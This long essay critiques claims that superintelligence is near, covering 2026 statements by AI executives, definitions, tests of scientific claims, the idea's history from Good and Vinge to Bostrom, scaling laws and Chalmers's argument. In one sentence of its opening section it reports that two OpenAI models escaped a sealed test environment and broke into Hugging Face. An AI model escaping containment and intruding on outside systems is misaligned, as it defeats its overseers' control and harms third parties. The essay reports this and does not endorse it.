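# Critiques of superintelligence: its roots in transhumanism and whether claims that it is near are scientific

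## What superintelligence means and what is claimed about it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Today the word nearly always refers to a machine. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies said publicly that such a machine was close or already existed. Others, including some in the same industry, called these claims nonsense.

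### The statements of 2026

The singularity is a supposed point beyond which technological change outruns human prediction or control. At the end of January, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, described a social network on which AI agents posted messages to one another as "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). In May, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He said he chose the words deliberately in an interview for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026).

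Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He went further on a podcast, which the University of Sydney (2026) dates to 25 July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that mentioned the break-in.

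The boldest claims came in November. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Two days later Musk posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. The same day Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, published a post that began "Superintelligence is arriving."

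Unlike the other posts, Wang's contains an argument. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes how it starts. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 began solving the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Those problems demand more reasoning than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. Wang argued that raw intelligence was therefore no longer what limited the models. They lacked context, knowledge of particular fields and practical skill, and two years of work on those gaps produced models that write software, find security holes and carry out tasks on their own. Now a model has helped to settle what may be the hardest problem in mathematics. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang's description of the remaining gaps as "domain-specific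 know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Wang concluded that AI would probably outperform the best humans in nearly every field.

Much of this assumes that other fields are like mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in a day, but no comparable check exists for a new drug or an economic policy. "Experimentation" could therefore be a far larger gap than its place at the end of Wang's list suggests.

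Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". Yet the headline of Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents him as believing that human-level AI already exists. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies, rejected the whole set of claims: "no matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet". The Week quotes his complaint about the executives making these claims: "none of them has actually defined what they mean".

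### The terms

Marcus is largely right about the executives on that last point, but definitions do exist. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched a petition against developing AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The two definitions are nearly the same. Both require broad ability and a clear margin over humans, and neither mentions consciousness, which Huang included in his dismissal. The petition's definition is stricter in one respect, because outperforming "all humans" means beating the best specialist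 in each field. The mathematician I. J. Good had already required this of his "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that the comparison between humans and machines makes no sense, because there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". The objection applies to loose talk of machines "catching up". It is weaker against Bostrom's definition, which compares performance domain by domain and so doesn't need a single scale. But Bostrom still has to say which domains count.

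Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, but people disagree widely about what that requires. Huang thinks AI has already achieved it. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists some of them: writing Oscar-quality screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system that could do all ten would be much of the way to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

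Whether the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. According to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, a Vietnamese report, Huang told a conference on 14 September that the world had already entered the age of superintelligence if one judges task by task, giving driving and protein analysis as examples. The model qualifies by that standard, since mathematicians had failed at this task for 167 years and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It does not qualify by Bostrom's standard, because a theorem is an achievement in one domain, and Wang himself allows that models still have gaps to close before they greatly surpass people in every field. Further experiments would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the word means. Everything below uses Bostrom's definition.

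"Singularity" is an even looser term. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts two versions. For the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the word popular, it is an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. In a 2025 essay, Altman described a gentle process that begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal. Hassabis told Albergotti that the word "means the era that we're in". A person can therefore say that the singularity has begun in Altman's sense without contradicting someone who denies that it has begun in Kurzweil's.

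Superintelligence might come about through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that succeed them and each generation is better at this work than the last. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until it produces superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement doesn't have to lead to an explosion, because it can slow down if each further gain takes more effort than the one before.

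Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Several critics hold that belief in superintelligence grew out of it. Where a belief came from is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it, but people on every side confuse the two. According to TechCentral.ie, Huang has suggested that theorists who speculate about the singularity often want to seem intellectually superior. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were talking nonsense "just to keep the hype afloat". Both could be right about the motives without having shown that superintelligence is far off.

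### Four claims that often travel together

A sentence such as "superintelligence is arriving" packs in at least four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. The capability of AI is rising fast.
3. AI will soon drive its own improvement.
4. Superintelligence will arrive by a given date.

The last of these claims is an imminence claim if the date it gives is within about ten years. It entails that superintelligence is possible, but the four claims are otherwise fairly independent, and people in the debate accept some and reject others.

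The claim that superintelligence is possible is the least contested. Someone can accept that a machine could in principle outthink every human and still expect no such machine this century. The claim that AI is progressing rapidly also has wide support, including from people who see no singularity. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, thinks AI is "advancing unusually fast" but finds "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control".

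Opinion is divided over AI's self-improvement. Bostrom sees only its "first stirrings", and says that working with today's systems is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems don't keep learning from experience. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) quotes Wang as expecting coming models to be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". Crowcroft grants that AI has slowly begun to contribute to its own improvement, but is unimpressed because people have always used tools to make better tools, and in computing have done so since the first compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats AI-written code as proof of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that AI will behave like earlier tools, none of which could take over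 the toolmaker's reasoning.

Predictions of when superintelligence will arrive differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it one to ten years away. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, just to match the full range of human skills. Common Dreams reported that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the uproar over Wang's post by saying, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming."

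Arguments about superintelligence go wrong when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI's mathematical ability has risen fast. It is evidence for self-improvement only to the extent that the skill that proves theorems also produces better AI models. Predicting a date also requires knowing how quickly the improvements compound and what else limits them, and the proof provides little evidence about either. Wang's post moves from the proof to self-improvement to a date in a few paragraphs. Many of the replies to it make a similar mistake by treating evidence against one claim as evidence against the others. No model today is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which refutes Musk's claim but not the AI Futures Project's forecast.

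### Five tests

Claims about superintelligence can be judged by five standards that scientists routinely apply to claims about a new drug or particle: a clear definition, a stated mechanism, a prediction that could fail, a valid measurement, and checking by people with no stake in the answer.

Without a clear definition of superintelligence, two people can look at the same evidence and never agree on whether it has arrived. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold. The petition's phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" is fairly clear, though it needs a list of tasks, while "foothills" is too vague. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks are an attempt to define AGI concretely, but someone still has to decide what counts as a screenplay of Oscar quality.

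A mechanism explains how the present state leads to the predicted one. A forecast without a mechanism only extends a curve past the data, and the trend may not continue. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warned in Live Science against relying on the feeling of standing at a critical point. From any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks steep and the path behind looks flat. Altman's "This is the moment" would have felt just as apt at many earlier moments. People who claim that superintelligence is near usually offer recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. It is at least the right kind of explanation, since we can check whether it is under way.

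Observations cannot support a claim that would fit any possible observation. Until recently, some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to stand until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. That forecast named an event and a date, so it could be checked, and it proved too cautious. Marcus's claim that a singularity will not come this decade, if it ever comes, could also be proved wrong. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that in ten years people would realise they had been in the foothills now, a remark quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). His remark gives a date but no event that anyone could watch for. Altman's gentle singularity is also hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new thing that AI learns to do can count as another sign of it.

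Measuring intelligence raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A score can be accurate and still reflect something else. Psychologists have long asked this question about intelligence tests for people. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge mistakes its typed conversation for a person's, illustrates the problem. Researchers have claimed for years that AI systems pass it, and Seth calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence".

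Outside checking guards against both error and self-interest, and the Riemann proof is an unusually good example. Alpöge works for the company whose model he was praising, and he announced the result in the week of that company's stock market flotation. But he released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day two organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified it using several independent checking programs. They certified the theorem but not how much of the work was Claude's, which is what matters most for a claim about AI. The evidence for that still comes mainly from Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances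 beyond his command of the mathematics. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had yet to decide whether to award its million-dollar prize. People who announce breakthroughs are not the only ones with a stake in claims about AI. Huang, who sells the chips, told Axios that he wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape AI policy.

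A claim can fail one of these tests and still be true. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he had no adequate mechanism. He was right, though the geologists were not unreasonable given the evidence they had. A failed test is a reason to hold a claim with less confidence, but it is not evidence for the opposite claim. The vagueness of the word "singularity", for example, is no reason to think that superintelligence is a long way off.

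## How the idea reached the AI companies

Transhumanists and computer scientists brought the idea of superintelligence to the companies that now say they are building it. The transhumanists wrote about it, argued over it and found early funding for it, while the computer scientists built the systems that made it look achievable. The two groups were never fully separate, because the central argument came from a statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

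### Forerunners

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904. He measured progress by the world's coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years since 1840. In his autobiography, he justified this by remarking that nineteenth-century society already measured itself that way. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how he then extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had no figures for thought, so his data didn't support the extension.

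Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist, published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957. He wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" as a whole. The essay called for "techniques of spiritual development" and, as Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism*, contained none of the technological prediction that Huxley and his circle otherwise delighted in. Huxley's friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was converging on a final unity of minds, the Omega Point. According to Fisher and Severini, the writer Megan O'Gieblyn has found strong resemblances between Teilhard and later believers in a singularity, and possibly a direct link. But neither Huxley nor Teilhard made the argument about machines that design better machines.

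The word "singularity" came from mathematicians. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend, who had died in 1957, Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a function behaves so wildly near an essential singularity that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. If the two men meant the term strictly, it was a metaphor for unpredictability and had little to do with speed.

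People often credit von Neumann with the word "singularity", but Ulam put no quotation marks around the sentence containing it and did not say which of them chose the word. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste". Nothing in the passage concerns intelligent machines. Von Neumann came closer to the modern idea in his 1949 lectures, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Von Neumann thought that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while one above that level can build more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive". He did not extend this claim to intelligence.

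### Turing and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing proposed a machine that would learn from experience, with a human teacher working two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. He thought that once the method had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, so they could learn for longer than people can, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. He did not say that they would design their successors.

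Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, added that step. He first published it in a 1959 IBM research report on perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural network. Muehlhauser quotes Good's statement that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine".

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how people might get that far. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever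 had.

He gave the argument its final form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

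The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption about the size and speed of each improvement. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good offered no reason to rule this out. His definition also assumes a lot, since a machine that beats every person at everything is already superintelligent before it has improved anything.

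Good was less certain than people who quote him tend to be. In 1962 he wrote that machines might reach a limit and end up "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", translating languages and writing poetry at great speed but without inspiration. He also wondered whether a very large artificial brain might become impossible to organise, as some businesses do. If there was a limit, he put his hope in "specially bred men and women", a remark that gives some support to critics who link the idea to eugenics. He thought it more likely that there was no limit, and guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978.

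Good's sources were computer scientists. The notes to his 1962 essay cite Turing, Arthur Samuel's program that learned to play draughts, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and a survey of AI by Marvin Minsky. They do not mention Huxley. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes the models now in use. But few of his colleagues took up his argument about an intelligence explosion. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* quotes him calling it "curious" that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

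### The transhumanists

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, revived the idea in 1983, when he wrote in a magazine that a singularity was coming. Fisher and Severini report that he wrote that the process that would produce it "cannot yet be predicted", but thought this unimportant. He made a fuller case ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge suspected that improving people would be easier than building a mind from nothing.

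Vinge used the word "singularity" differently from von Neumann. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had normal progress in mind, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who estimated that hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away. In 1988 Moravec had warned that intelligent machines would threaten human existence, but he favoured building them anyway because he thought only a fast-growing culture could expect to survive plagues and asteroids.

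Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex chip design, and no machine would ever "wake up".

The transhumanist movement began with a different aim, defeating death. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972. Farman notes that Ettinger did not refer to Julian Huxley, so even the movement's name may not come directly from Huxley's 1957 essay. In California in the late 1980s, Max More, a British philosopher, and a collaborator who called himself Tom Morrow founded the journal *Extropy* and then the Extropy Institute.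 They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency toward disorder. The Extropians hoped technology would bring control over the body, the brain and matter. Many were libertarians who feared that regulation would get in the way.

In 1991 the Extropians opened an email list, and one of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for a person who believes in the singularity. Muehlhauser, who ran a research institute that grew out of this circle, traces ideas that Bostrom and others later published to the list. It is hard to check him, because the subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Other connections are on paper. When the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's concept in 1998, Bostrom and More both contributed. Ray Kurzweil's website reprints Vinge's essay under the title *What is the Singularity?*

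Kurzweil, an inventor known for a machine that reads aloud to blind people, turned the idea into a law of history, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that a single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near its limits. Before progress stalls, a new technology takes over and begins a steeper curve, as transistors did after vacuum tubes. In his account, the result is "a cascade of S-curves" whose overall outline is exponential. He traced this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and predicted that it would lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

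Kurzweil's pattern, in which a new computing technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, reasonably describes computing up to 2005, when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. It is a law only if a replacement always arrives in time, and the only reason to expect this is that replacements arrived before. Kurzweil also extends the pattern to the history of the universe. This repeats Henry Adams's mistake of extending a trend in coal production to human thought, because molecules, brains and computer chips have no common unit of progress.

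Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had come to the subject through the same circle, wanted to build a superintelligent machine. In 2000 he redefined a Singularitarian as someone who works to bring the singularity about, and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make it so. In 2007 he complained that people were using "singularity" for three incompatible ideas. Good expected a sudden jump in intelligence, Vinge expected a point past which nobody could predict anything, and Kurzweil expected a smooth curve, which he extended well beyond that point.

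The circle's members never agreed on how an intelligence explosion would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects several years of argument over whether one AI system could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson, who expected progress to come from many sources and spread through the economy, thought it very unlikely.

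Bostrom brought the subject into academic philosophy. In a 1998 paper he compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in computer hardware, and argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. The same year he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. The Extropy Institute did not close until 2006, although Farman writes that the association followed its dissolution. In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made the subject more respectable. Fisher and Severini note that by 2009 he was treating a posthuman future as conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible.

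His book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the assumption that Good's fourth step needs. Bostrom set the speed of improvement equal to "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence *I*. With *R* for recalcitrance and *c* for a constant, that gives

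d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*

If *R* stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no explosion. If *R* falls as *I* rises, growth is faster than exponential. Predicting which of these would happen requires knowing how *R* changes as *I* rises, but in 2014 nobody had measured *R* for a system that improves itself, because no such system existed.

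### Machine learning and scaling

The systems behind the claims of 2026 came from a research tradition that usually had more modest goals, such as reading handwriting or translating documents. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned to sort simple images by adjusting the strength of its connections. Only one of its layers could learn, which limited it to simple distinctions. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly.

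Such networks needed more data and computing power than researchers then had. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained one on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors. They entered it in a contest to name the objects in pictures, where its error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network design that handles all the words in a passage at once. They tested it mainly on translation, but nearly all of today's language models are based on it.

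Researchers then discovered that language models improved predictably as they got bigger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and training, loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore cut the loss by about 16 per cent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the balance between model size and training text. Their model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion that had used the same computing budget, because theirs had trained on several times as much text.

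These results gave companies a reason to spend enormous sums, since they could estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. But the curve shows diminishing returns, with no point at which steady improvement turns into an explosion. It also does not show what level of loss would amount to human intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

The Singularitarians had not expected progress to come this way. In an undated statement, the Singularity Institute said it suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". Moravec and Kurzweil, who put more weight on computing power, seem to have been closer. But they were thinking mainly of cheaper hardware, and much of the growth in training compute since 2012 came from companies buying more hardware.

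The two traditions sometimes worked together. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system a goal that is hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second network learned to predict the answers, and the robot was rewarded according to its predictions. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. Christiano wanted to keep advanced AI under human control, the problem that had occupied Yudkowsky and Bostrom. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, so research motivated by worry about superintelligence contributed to the product that set off the commercial race.

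### The links to the companies

DeepMind has the best-documented personal links to the transhumanists. Shane Legg, who founded it in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and has credited a book by Kurzweil with shaping his forecasts. He and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who by then was warning that such work would end in catastrophe, so a document from 2015, when OpenAI was founded, would be stronger evidence.

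Anthropic's links run mainly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took up the risks of AI partly because of Bostrom. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant-maker disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's founders may have got their belief in very powerful AI from that circle, but these ties only establish who knew whom. It is also plausible that the belief came from their own research, since four of them, Dario Amodei, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-wrote the scaling paper and had watched the trend appear in their own data.

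There is no record of a comparable link between Meta's superintelligence laboratory and the transhumanists. Mark Zuckerberg set up the laboratory in 2025, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for about half of Alexandr Wang's data-labelling company, Scale AI, and staffed it largely by hiring from rivals. He most likely took the word "superintelligence" from those rivals.

The early funding is also well documented. Peter Thiel, who had funded the Singularity Institute, became one of DeepMind's first investors after meeting Hassabis and Legg around the time of the 2010 summit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another of the institute's donors, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. DeepMind might not have got started without such people, because in 2010 few ordinary investors would back a company that said it was aiming at general intelligence.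 But far larger sums came later from big technology companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and many billions more afterwards, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. These companies had obvious commercial reasons to invest, which are enough to explain their decisions without a transhumanist motive.

Of the texts that reached the AI companies, Bostrom's book is the easiest to trace. Musk recommended it publicly in August 2014. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject, and that December the two men and several others founded OpenAI. Both had certainly read the book and taken it seriously, but they might have founded the company without it, since they also had reason to fear Google's lead after it bought DeepMind.

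Arguments are the hardest thing to trace, because two people can arrive at the same one independently. In 1993 Vinge wrote that passing laws against advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In a May 2015 email, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The reasoning is nearly identical, but nothing shows that Altman took it from Vinge, and anyone who remembered the nuclear arms race could have thought of it.

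### Where today's claims come from

The claim that superintelligence is possible goes back to Turing and Good, who were working on computers and had no apparent debt to transhumanism. The claim that AI is improving fast rests almost entirely on machine learning. The transhumanists' main contribution was to continue discussing Good's argument for an intelligence explosion during forty years when most AI researchers ignored it. They also supplied much of the vocabulary, including "singularity" and the "takeoff" in Altman's essay. Predicted dates for superintelligence draw on both transhumanism and machine learning. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil began the practice of predicting a year by extrapolating trends in computer hardware, and forecasters now do something similar with measurements of what AI models can do.

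Wang's post combines the two traditions. He cites progress in machine learning, from o3 to the Riemann proof, and expects the self-improving machines that Good described to come next. The scaling curves don't support that expectation, because they describe what happens when people build larger models, not how fast AI could improve itself.

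## The case that superintelligence may be near

Good never showed that each machine would improve on the last by enough, or quickly enough, to cause an explosion. People who now think superintelligence may be near have tried to fill this gap with arguments that don't depend on one another. Some argue that a human-level machine would, by its nature, lead to a far more intelligent one. Others point out that AI's abilities have risen steadily with computing power and research, and see no reason for the rise to stop at the human level. Many add that even a modest chance of such a drastic change is reason enough to act.

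### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who works mainly on consciousness, turned Good's few sentences into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

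1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion true by definition.

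Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so a detailed enough simulation of it would behave as a brain does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The philosopher John Searle objected that a program might copy a person's behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers answers by judging intelligence on behaviour alone, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that exploits them too. This would mean AI is still possible, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will arrive "before long", because nobody knows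 how to build such a device.

The premise that AI will lead to AI+ depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation isn't either, because a better simulation is only a more faithful copy. Chalmers thought machine learning probably was extendible. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

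Good's argument had a gap at the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers fills it with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis could fail because of diminishing returns, an objection the philosopher David Thorstad has since argued at length. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can have enormous effects. For example, Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this comparison doesn't answer the objection, because it shows that more intelligence gets better results without showing whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

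His other defence is better. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the thesis has to hold for 49 generations.

Chalmers also answers people who, like Riemer and Peter, doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. He replaces intelligence with two abilities. The first must amplify itself, as programming might if better programmers can build still better ones. The second is whatever ability people care about, such as curing diseases or winning wars. If the two are correlated closely enough, an explosion in the first brings an explosion in the second. He calls the strength of that correlation "a substantive open question".

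None of this supports the claim that superintelligence is near. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so superintelligence would also come within centuries, allowing an extra century or so. The philosopher Prinz (2013) remarked that on this timetable nobody now alive will see it unless people learn to live much longer. Chalmers chose long time spans to make his premises easy to accept. He thought "within years" was reasonable for the later steps, but he also wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and he put the chance of its arriving by 2100 at somewhere over one half. A date in the next ten years requires two further claims, that human-level AI is nearly here and that the later steps will take years instead of decades, and these need a different kind of evidence.

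### The argument from trends

Most proponents base their case on AI's recent progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in other fields. More generally, capability has risen in a fairly regular way as companies have used more computing power and done more research. Companies are still increasing both, and no one has identified a barrier near the human level. Proponents therefore expect capability to pass that level and keep rising.

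There are good reasons to doubt that human intelligence is a natural ceiling. Chalmers observes that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre. In some narrow fields, machines have already passed human level and kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

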